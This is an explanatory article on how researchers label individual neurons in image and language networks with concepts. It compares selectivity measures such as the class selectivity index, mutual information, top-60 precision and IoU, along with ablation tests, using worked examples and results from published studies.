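# Selectivity and ablation tests of whether neurons encode the concepts they are labelled with

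## What does a neuron's label claim, and what would test it?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing elements called neurons or units. To find out how a trained network works, researchers often label individual neurons with concepts such as "bus", "airplane" or "positive sentiment". Each label is a guess, and two kinds of measurement test it. Selectivity measures compare the neuron's response to the labelled concept with its response to everything else. Ablation measures record what the network does worse when the neuron is switched off. The two test different things, so a neuron can do well on one and badly on the other.

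### Neurons and activations

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy case in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the sum is 0.666. The function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

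Many image networks are convolutional, and "neuron" has a slightly different meaning in them. A small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the whole image and produces a grid of values called a feature map. Some researchers call the grid a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it, but most work on labels treats the whole map as one neuron. To get a single number per image, experimenters take the map's average or its peak. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count such a neuron as active when its activation is above zero.

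### Where labels come from

The most direct way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a neuron, cropped to the regions that activated it. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme.

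Labels can also come from annotated images instead of workers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%, and a separate vision model marked the regions that showed each of 1,825 concepts. They labelled each neuron with the concept whose regions best overlapped the neuron's regions.

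Language models now usually label the neurons of other language models. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI started this in 2023. For each of the 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL, an older model, they had GPT-4 write a description based on text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron.

If a neuron is labelled "bus", looking only at its strongest inputs won't show which bus pictures it failed to respond to, and will show little about what else makes it respond moderately. Even the strongest inputs can fit several labels. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron whose top images seemed to fit both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They used an image generator to make new pictures of each and measured how reliably the neuron responded. The rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

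### Four claims in one label

Someone who calls a neuron a "bus neuron" may mean any of four things, and it's often unclear which.

| Claim | What it predicts | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to buses | Pictures with a bus activate it | Selectivity |
| It responds to little else | When it is active, there is nearly always a bus | Selectivity |
| The network uses it to recognise buses | With the neuron off, the network recognises buses less well | Ablation |
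| It can drive the output | With the neuron forced high, the network acts as if a bus were there | Setting the activation by hand |

None of these claims implies the next. A neuron that is active on every image responds to every bus, but its activity doesn't distinguish buses from anything else. A neuron that responds only to red double-decker buses is highly selective for buses but misses most of them. And a neuron could track buses perfectly without any later layer using its output.

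The experiments of Bau and colleagues touch on all four. Their scene network was trained without an "airplane" label, yet one neuron, unit 150, came to respond to airplanes. On a different collection of photographs, a threshold on that neuron's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy. This is evidence about both whether the neuron responds to airplanes and whether it responds to other things.

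To study how the network uses its neurons, the researchers forced individual neurons to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell "ski resort" from other scenes. The four neurons whose removal did the most harm turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't test the labels, because the researchers picked the neurons by the damage and only then looked at what they were labelled. A test would have to use the label to predict the damage before removing the neuron.

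They did run the test that way on a second kind of network, which generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 neurons that best matched "tree", and the area of trees in the generated pictures fell by 53.3% while buildings stayed as they were. They also chose 20 "door" neurons and forced their activations high at particular spots. New doors appeared on buildings, but almost never in trees or in the sky. So the door neurons can change the output, but their effect at a given spot depends on the rest of the network. These results are about sets of 20 neurons, and they don't show that any one of the 20 would pass the test alone.

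Much of the literature uses a weaker criterion. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a common one, that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. This covers the two selectivity claims but neither of the causal ones. Even one selectivity claim can hold without the other. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out that a neuron with a high average activation on pictures of the concept may also fire strongly on many other things.

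In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give each description several separate scores. Their purity score drops when text without the concept also produces high activations, and their faithfulness score measures whether directly changing the activation makes the model write more about the concept. In one of their examples, activations were high for the word "each" but also for many unrelated words, so "each" accurately described only part of the behaviour.

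### Hits, misses and false alarms

The two selectivity claims come down to counting. Sort every input in the probing dataset (the set of inputs on which someone tests the label) by whether the concept is present and whether the neuron is active. Here is an invented bus neuron on 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a bus:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Bus present | 80 | 20 |
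| No bus | 495 | 9,405 |

Recall is the share of bus pictures that activate the neuron, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of activating pictures that show a bus, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The base rate is the share of all pictures that show a bus, here 1%. A neuron that activated at random would have a precision of about 1%, so 14% means the neuron carries information about buses, even though about six in seven of the pictures that activate it don't show one.

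Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same neuron were tested on 5,000 bus pictures and 5,000 others, and responded to each kind at the same rates as before, its precision would rise to 94%. The airplane neuron's 85.6% accuracy is a balanced figure, which gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, although airplanes made up only two of the 1,000 object classes in the test collection. If the error rate were the same for airplanes and non-airplanes, and all the classes were the same size, only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more airplanes.

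Researchers must choose the activation level above which a neuron counts as active. Bau and colleagues used the top 1% of a neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted anything above zero, and used that threshold to check 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored best. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled as detecting four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003, and also responded in a sentence about improving a website. Across the 300 neurons, recall averaged 0.64 and precision 0.50.

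(Anyone who looks up those figures will find the names swapped. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which turns precision into recall and recall into precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, do the same.)

### When the single neuron is the wrong unit

Labelling a neuron with a concept assumes a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts, which networks often lack. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so any single label for it will have poor precision. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

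In the opposite arrangement, redundancy, several neurons carry the same information, so losing one changes little. The picture generators studied by Bau and colleagues appear to contain an example. One neuron was a decent indicator of large windows, but the network often drew large windows while that neuron was inactive, which suggests that other neurons could also produce them. Switching off a correctly labelled neuron might therefore not visibly change the output.

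Researchers can also study directions or groups of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as one unit, and the two tables above apply to it unchanged. For groups, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests. The first switches off the group to see whether a prediction depends on it. The second switches off nearly everything else in the same layers to see whether the group is enough to produce the prediction.

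### Two borrowed methods

Both kinds of test come from neuroscience. In the classic recordings from visual cortex, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the 1950s, an experimenter sweeps a bar of light across an animal's field of view at different angles and records how fast a cell fires at each. A graph of firing rate against angle is called a tuning curve. A tuning index summarizes the curve as one number by comparing the cell's response at the angle where it fires fastest with its response at the perpendicular angle. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted such indices to artificial networks, using classes of image in place of angles.

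Selectivity measures borrowed from neuroscience may have brought a weakness with them, which is that they can make an unselective cell look selective. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) simulated a cell with no preference, added random noise and computed the usual index. The result was 0.58, when the true value was 0. This happens because the experimenter picks the "preferred" angle after seeing the responses, and the largest response is partly luck. Activations in a trained network are usually repeatable, but the test images are still a sample, so picking the best match out of 1,825 concepts can cause some of the same inflation.

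Ablation descends from lesion studies. In the 19th century, Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems to see what they could no longer do. In the 20th, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, such evidence is convincing when the lesion impairs one function and leaves another intact. The equivalent test in a network compares target damage, the loss on inputs that involve the labelled concept, with off-target damage, the loss on all other inputs.

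Forcing a neuron's activation high also has a precedent in neuroscience. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* contrasts the methods for studying a brain area that responds to movement. Inactivating the area can show that motion perception needs it, and stimulating it can show that its activity is enough to change what a person sees, while recording alone shows neither.

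Silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically hard, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, but in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any neuron, observe every other one, and then restore it. Researchers who study artificial networks therefore have little reason to stop at measuring selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticise many researchers for stopping there and assuming that a selective neuron is responsible for some distinct part of the network's behaviour. They prefer predictions that could fail, for example that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

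### What a false label costs

How much a wrong label matters depends on how someone uses it. Someone who uses a neuron only to detect when a concept is present needs only the two selectivity claims to be true. With the averages that Huang and colleagues found, this detector would miss about a third of the cases, and half of its alarms would be false. In a safety check, the misses are probably more dangerous, because an auditor may take an inactive neuron as proof that the concept is absent.

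An engineer who wants to remove or change a behaviour by editing the neurons labelled with it needs the causal claims to hold, and good selectivity scores don't establish those. When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their GPT-4 labels and intervened on them, the effect on most tasks was about the same as for neurons chosen at random. An engineer who relied on those labels could change hundreds of neurons and leave the unwanted behaviour in place.

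## How is a neuron's selectivity measured?

Researchers have at least seven measures to quantify a label's two selectivity claims, and these can give opposite results for the same neuron. Most of the measures come from work on networks that classify photographs, so the concept below is usually a class, such as "Monarch butterfly".

### Comparing averages

The class selectivity index, which some papers call CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity), comes from Morcos and colleagues. They averaged a neuron's activation over the test images of each class and took the class with the highest average as the preferred one. Then they computed:

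index = (mean on preferred class − mean on all other classes) / (mean on preferred class + mean on all other classes)

For a convolutional neuron, activations were first averaged over the feature map. For ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, the selectivity index runs from 0, when every class has the same average activation, to 1, when images of only one class activate the neuron. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) computed the index for every class and used the largest value as the neuron's overall selectivity.

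The index depends only on the ratio between the two means. If the preferred mean is r times the other, the index is (r − 1)/(r + 1), so a ratio of 3 gives 0.5 and a ratio of 19 gives 0.9.

A neuron can have a high index even if it misses most images in its target class and responds mostly to images from other classes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 100 images each, and a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 25. It is 25 on 40 of the 100 images in the target class and on 1,998 of the 99,900 other images (for example, two in each other class). The mean activation is 40 × 25 / 100 = 10 for the target class and 1,998 × 25 / 99,900 = 0.5 for the other images, so the index is (10 − 0.5) / (10 + 0.5) = 0.905. But the neuron misses 60 of the 100 target images, so its recall is 0.40, and only 40 of the 2,038 images that activate it are in the target class, so its precision is about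 2%.

The index does not reflect the low recall because it uses averages, which do not show how activation is spread across images. For 100 images, a mean of 10 could come from all 100 at 10, from 40 at 25 and the rest at 0, or from one at 1,000 and the rest at 0, and the index would be the same. Even a neuron that responds to only one photograph in the whole dataset has an index of 1.

The precision is low because target images are rare. This neuron is 20 times as likely to fire on a target image as on any other image, but there are 999 other images for every target. If a neuron is simply on or off, the ratio of its mean activations equals the ratio of its firing rates. So with 1,000 equally common classes, an index of about 0.9 always means a precision of about 2%, whatever the recall. A precision of 50% would need a ratio of 999, which is an index of 0.998.

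A common statistic, d-prime, divides the gap between the two means by the typical standard deviation around them. This helps with the first problem only. The neuron above has a d-prime of about 1.05, so it would pass the selectivity threshold of 0.65 used by Lado and Dobs (2025) in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, even though 98% of its firings are off target.

Lado and Dobs ran four such measures on one network that recognises both faces and objects. When they scored each position in a feature map separately, an index of the same form as above, with a threshold of 0.3, flagged up to 20% of positions as face-selective. D-prime and two significance tests flagged at most 3%. When they scored whole feature maps, d-prime flagged the most, up to 35%. How strict a measure is therefore depends on what it is applied to, and any count of "selective neurons" depends heavily on the choice of measure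 and threshold.

### Information about the class

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, in bits:

mutual information = H(class) − H(class, given the activation)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. With 1,000 equally common classes, H(class) is 9.97 bits. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information because a neuron with a little information about every class has a low selectivity index.

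The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a neuron is on for every image in 500 of the classes and off for the other 500. Its index is only 0.33, but it carries one bit because it halves the possibilities. The neuron in the worked example has an index of 0.905 but carries 0.0013 bits. Even a perfect detector of one class in a thousand carries only 0.011 bits, because its activation usually rules out only that class. High mutual information therefore doesn't support a label that names a single class, since it shows that the neuron is informative but not what it is informative about.

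The two measures diverge in real networks too. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization, a technique that keeps activations on a common scale during training. Batch normalization lowered the neurons' selectivity index but raised their mutual information.

A version of mutual information is in use for language models. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, scored how well a neuron's activations separate k concepts, such as the topics of news articles. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the pooled activations minus the average entropy within each concept. When every concept has equal weight, this is exactly the mutual information between concept and activation. Their score is:

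separability = √(divergence / log₂ k)

They preferred this to averages or on/off counts because many neurons were active for all the topics but in different ranges. Some ranges overlapped completely and others barely overlapped, and a count of active neurons would treat both cases alike. Across four news topics, neurons in Google's Gemma-2-2B had an average score of 0.366. A neuron with that score carries about 0.27 of the two bits needed to identify the topic, so a typical neuron is a weak indicator of the topic.

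### The strongest responses

The most popular measure ignores averages and looks at the top of the ranking. It grew out of the 2014 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had workers name a theme for each neuron's 60 strongest images. They called the share that fitted the neuron's precision and used 0.75, or 45 images out of 60, as the bar for further analysis. Later work replaced the workers with the dataset's own classes:

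top-60 precision = (images from the most frequent class among the top 60) / 60

and took a score above 0.75 as the mark of an "object detector". This is a stronger reading than the original one. The workers in 2014 could name any theme, and they sorted their themes into six kinds, from simple colours and textures through object parts to whole scenes. A neuron could pass with the theme "blue".

Top-60 precision leaves out every image ranked below the sixtieth. In a dataset of several hundred thousand photographs, that is more than 99.9% of them, so the score does not measure recall.

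A selectivity threshold is easier to reach by chance when the concept is common in the test data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built for Tamil, applies a similar measure to text. It counts a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. By that test, 44% of the model's active neurons were selective, against 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models. This threshold of 0.8 is easier to reach by chance than the 0.75 used in the image work, because Tamil made up about half of the tokens in the test, whereas an image class makes up about one photograph in a thousand. Tamil's share was 54% of tokens for the Gemma models, so about 1.5% of their neurons would pass if their top 20 tokens were random draws. A Gemma network with random weights, run as a control, reached 2.5%. This control was needed to show that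 the trained models' rates are well above that of an untrained network.

Passing the test also did not make a neuron easy to understand. Labelling agents working blind found one clear function in 30% of 120 sampled Agaram neurons and in 45–46% of the Gemma ones, although Agaram ranked above Gemma on selectivity.

### Strict separation and the best threshold

Localist selectivity is at the opposite extreme from the top-60 measure because it counts every image. A neuron is localist for a class if it responds more strongly to every member of the class than to any non-member. The idea descends from the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. The test is all or nothing, so a neuron fails whether one image violates the condition or all of them do.

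Recall at perfect precision is the share of class members that activate a neuron more strongly than any non-member does. A score of 1 means that the neuron is localist. A single mislabelled photograph can reduce the score to 0 if it activates the neuron most strongly. A less strict variant sets the threshold where precision is 95%.

Maximum informedness looks for the best compromise instead. Specificity is the share of non-members that stay below the threshold, and for each class and each possible threshold:

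informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A neuron that responds at random scores 0 on informedness, and one that separates a class perfectly from the others scores 1. Researchers take the highest value over all classes and thresholds. Recall is measured only within the class and specificity only outside it, so informedness doesn't depend on how rare the class is. This is also a weakness, because a neuron can score high for a rare class even when most of the inputs that activate it belong to other classes.

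Here is how the neuron from the worked example does on all six measures:

| Measure | Score | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.905 | Spread within each class, and rarity |
| Mutual information | 0.0013 of 9.97 bits | Which class the information concerns |
| Top-60 precision for the target class | About 0.02, with ties in random order | Every image outside the top 60 |
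| Localist selectivity | No | How close the neuron came |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | Class members ranked below the first non-member |
| Maximum informedness | 0.38 | Rarity |

### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

The fullest comparison on real neurons is by Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They studied AlexNet, an influential 2012 image network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They used only the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, which should, if anything, make its neurons look more selective. They sampled 233 neurons from the last convolutional layer, conv5, and 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, the two hidden layers that follow it.

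In AlexNet's fc7 layer, 1,487 of the sampled neurons, or about two thirds, had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 of those had a top-60 precision above 0.9. None of the sampled neurons in any layer was localist, and none had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08. The neuron that reached 0.08, fc7.255, had a class selectivity index of 0.9 and a top-60 precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

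The measures give different results for another Monarch neuron, fc6.1199. Its index is 0.92. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 0.98, which is well above the 0.75 threshold. But those 59 are under 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. Activations for the rest are scattered over the neuron's whole range, from 0 to 95, and the average for all Monarchs is about 39. The activation is exactly 0 for 72 of the Monarchs, as it is for most photographs unrelated to butterflies.

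Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also many other images. The neuron's maximum informedness is high, at 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of over 99% at the threshold that achieves it.

The paper uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. Its methods section defines it as the share of non-members above the threshold. By that definition a rate of 99% is impossible here, because an informedness of 0.82 means at most 18% of non-members are above the threshold. In the results, the phrase means the share of images above the threshold that are off target, which is 1 minus precision. Even in that sense the figure is slightly too high, because with 72 Monarchs at zero, the paper's counts allow at most about 98.7%. For the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, the maximum is about 98%, but the paper again gives over 99%.

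Even after the correction, Gale and colleagues found that every neuron had an off-target share of at least 96% at its best threshold. How serious this is depends on how the neuron is used. Monarchs make up about one in 580 of the photographs, so a precision of even 2% is more than ten times the base rate, and combining many such neurons in a later layer could be useful. But someone who took each activation of a "Monarch detector" to mean a monarch was present would be wrong nearly every time.

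### Matching pixels

The measures so far ask whether a neuron responds to an image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, also asked where in the image it responds. Theirs was the original version of the overlap method that later labelled the airplane neuron. People, not a vision model, had outlined most of the nearly 1,200 concepts, and the cut-off for a neuron's region was the top 0.5% of its activations instead of the top 1%. Their score for the overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

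IoU = pixels in both the neuron's region and the concept's region / pixels in at least one of them

The intersection over union (IoU) was the total intersection across the dataset divided by the total union. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04.

This threshold is low. A neuron with equal precision and recall over pixels reaches it when both are just under 8%. The airplane neuron in the scene network that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 scored 0.09, which corresponds to about 17% on each if the two are equal, although its peak activation separated airplane photographs from others quite well.

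This is partly because the method fixes the size of the neuron's region in advance. If the region covers 0.5% of all pixels and the concept covers an eighth of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.04 even when the whole region lies inside the concept. The same limit applies to concepts that cover less than about one pixel in 5,000. These limits are rough, since the calculations leave out photographs with no annotation of the relevant kind, but they mean that a low IoU can reflect the size of the concept as well as the quality of the match.

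Still, not everything passes the 0.04 threshold. In the 2017 work, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, which preserves all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts that passed fell by 80%. They also found that changing the threshold changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than any absolute count, such as the 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours that Bau and colleagues matched in 2020 to the 512 neurons of a scene network's last convolutional layer. The method can score a neuron only on concepts that somebody has annotated, so a neuron that tracks something else will look uninterpretable or get the nearest available label.

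Gale and colleagues checked what a good IoU is worth by other measures. They took three neurons, each the best match for "bus" in its network, and ran ImageNet photographs through the networks:

| Network | Mean on buses | Mean on other images | Index | Top-60 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
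| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three respond more to buses on average, but none reaches 0.75, and the first has no bus photographs among its top 60. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a street scene with a bus in the background can count as a miss here even though the pixel measure counts the bus as a hit. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not a score of zero.

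### Whole classes or features?

Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden neurons they examined can't reasonably be called object detectors. The obvious objection is that they tested for the wrong thing, since a hidden neuron may encode a part or feature that several classes share. Such a neuron would score lower on every class-based measure even if it detected that part or feature reliably.

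A neuron can fail strict measures of selectivity even when its label is exactly right. About 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet are dog breeds. If a neuron in a network trained on ImageNet responded equally to every dog and to nothing else, "dog" would be a perfect label for it. But its class selectivity index would be 0.79 and its maximum informedness 0.88, because responses to the other 119 breeds count as errors when the neuron is scored on a single breed. Its recall at perfect precision would be 0 for every breed.

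In 2018, Zhou and colleagues described a neuron in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The images that activated it most strongly all centred on beds. "Bed" isn't one of the network's 365 scene classes, but beds are typical of bedrooms and youth hostels, and these were among the classes whose accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the neuron. Another neuron, in a network trained on objects, responded to wheels. Morcos and colleagues had allowed for such cases, noting that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

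Neuroscientists have had the same argument about face cells. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) recounts the argument that these cells may respond to visual features that are merely more common in faces, rather than to faces as such, because pictures of objects also activate them, though less often. The paper's recordings from body-selective cells in macaque monkeys suggest something similar, since overlapping features drove the responses to bodies and to objects.

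Given this reply, Gale and colleagues' results count strongly against class labels for AlexNet's hidden neurons, but they are little help in judging labels for parts, textures or shapes. They also ran a test that didn't rely on classes, though it too tested for whole objects. They used an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate a neuron and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common, with instructions to answer "no" if they shared only a colour, shape or texture. At least 80% of the volunteers agreed that the pictures shared an object for 4.3% of conv5 neurons, 3.1% of fc6 neurons and 59.3% of output neurons.

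One neuron from that experiment, conv5.183, shows how wrong a class label can be. The volunteers saw dogs in the pictures generated for it, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. The selectivity index would label it "monitor", because that class had the highest average activation.

The reply also proposes a new label, which needs its own test. If fc6.1199 really encodes an orange-and-black wing pattern, then "Monarch butterfly" was the wrong label, and someone has to test the new one on images annotated for that pattern. Without that test, "it encodes a feature" can be used to excuse any failure. The reply also doesn't help with the three bus neurons, because they were labelled "bus" by a method that could also have labelled them with a part, material or colour.

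### When activations can be negative

The class selectivity index stays between 0 and 1 only because ReLU activations are never negative. If a neuron averages 0.3 on its preferred class and −0.1 on everything else, the index is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the second mean is −0.29, the index is 59; at −0.3 it is undefined because the denominator is zero, and at −0.4 it is −7, although the neuron has barely changed. When both means are negative, the index is negative even though the preferred class has the higher mean.

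Many current language models replace ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, and then multiply the result, called the gate, by a second number that can have either sign. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in such a design the gate is positive about 25% of the time and the product about 50% of the time. For the product, the convention that a neuron is active when its activation is positive is therefore not very meaningful.

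Negative values also carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes the focus on large positive activations as a leftover from the ReLU era. In its experiments, setting only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons to zero made the models' grammar much worse.

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the sign of the activations. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) takes the absolute value of each activation, averages it over the tokens of a prompt and divides the difference between target and distractor prompts by the spread. This keeps the score well behaved, but the score can't distinguish a positive activation from a negative one of the same size. A neuron at +2 on every target prompt and −2 on every distractor gets a score of 0, even though it separates them perfectly.

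Comparing whole distributions avoids that. The 2026 work on language neurons plots each neuron's gate activations separately for seven languages and measures the area that each pair of curves shares:

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

Here p and q are the distributions of the activation v in two languages, and the overlap is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no values. A neuron is specific to English if its English distribution overlaps little with those of the other six languages, whether its English activations are high or low. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found with this method had a negative average activation on English text. The older measures it was tested against count how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language, so they can't detect a neuron that differs on English text only by being more negative.

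Several of the older image measures also work when activations can be negative. Recall at perfect precision and maximum informedness use only the order of the activations, so they don't treat zero specially, and mutual information doesn't depend on sign. The two order-based measures test only for high activations, so a researcher has to run them again with the signs reversed to find a neuron whose activation falls in response to the concept.

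## Which scores can tell a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow?

The class selectivity index picks a neuron's preferred class from a fixed list, and each photograph belongs to only one class. But labels can overlap. "Dog", "pet" and "animal" all fit a photograph of a poodle, and any of the three could be the right label for a neuron that responds to poodles. A label is too broad if it covers many inputs that leave the neuron inactive, which means low recall. It is too narrow if the neuron is also active on many inputs that the label doesn't cover, which means low precision. A useful score should fall in both cases, but most scores that researchers have used fail to do so in at least one.

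### Two lists and a score

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 earlier ways of evaluating labels reduce to the same calculation, which computes a score from two lists. The first, a, contains the neuron's activations on every input in the probing dataset. The second, c, has a 1 for each input that contains the labelled concept and a 0 for each that doesn't (or a probability, if the annotation is uncertain). The evaluations differ in the formula for the score, who or what fills in c, whether an entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token, and the choice of dataset.

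Their smallest example has six photographs, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the first three, so its activations are a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the right label is "pet".

| Label | c | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
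| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for "animal" because every photograph that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat" because every dog and every cat activates it. IoU is the only score that is highest for "pet" alone. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of the precision and recall columns.)

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also picks out "pet":

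F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Both need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Pearson correlation doesn't, because it uses the activations as they are:

correlation = Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (n × standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Here n is the number of inputs. The correlation is 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". It is undefined for "animal" because every photograph shows an animal, so c never varies and this dataset can't be used to test that label.

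Wrong labels are often too narrow or too broad. For example, "cat" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds to birds only when they are flying.

### Halving and doubling the label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two general checks on a score. Each check starts with a neuron and its correct label, or the best label available.

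1. For the missing labels test, change each 1 in c to 0 with probability one half. The new list stands for a label that is too narrow.
2. For the extra labels test, keep every 1 and turn randomly chosen 0s into 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. The new list stands for a label that is too broad.
3. Recompute the score each time. It should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers applied these checks to 18 scores, using real neurons from eight settings, including image classifiers, a bird-recognition network and two sizes of GPT-2. They also simulated ideal neurons that are active exactly when the concept is present, with concepts as common as one input in two and as rare as one in 10,000. A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, real and simulated.

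Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Two others were borderline, and the remaining 11 failed. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as a threshold changes. The percentages below are for real neurons.

| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
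|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, grouping inputs by neuron activity | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, grouping inputs by concept | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

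AUC is the chance that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of another. One version ranks inputs by c and compares those that activate the neuron with those that don't. The other ranks inputs by activation and compares those with the concept with those without it. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest.

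Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs contain the concept, and an ideal neuron is active on exactly those 100. If the label misses half of them, it still agrees with the neuron on 99,950 inputs, so accuracy only drops to 99.95%. If the label instead wrongly includes 100 other inputs, accuracy drops to 99.9%. Accuracy barely falls in either case because nearly all of the agreement comes from inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

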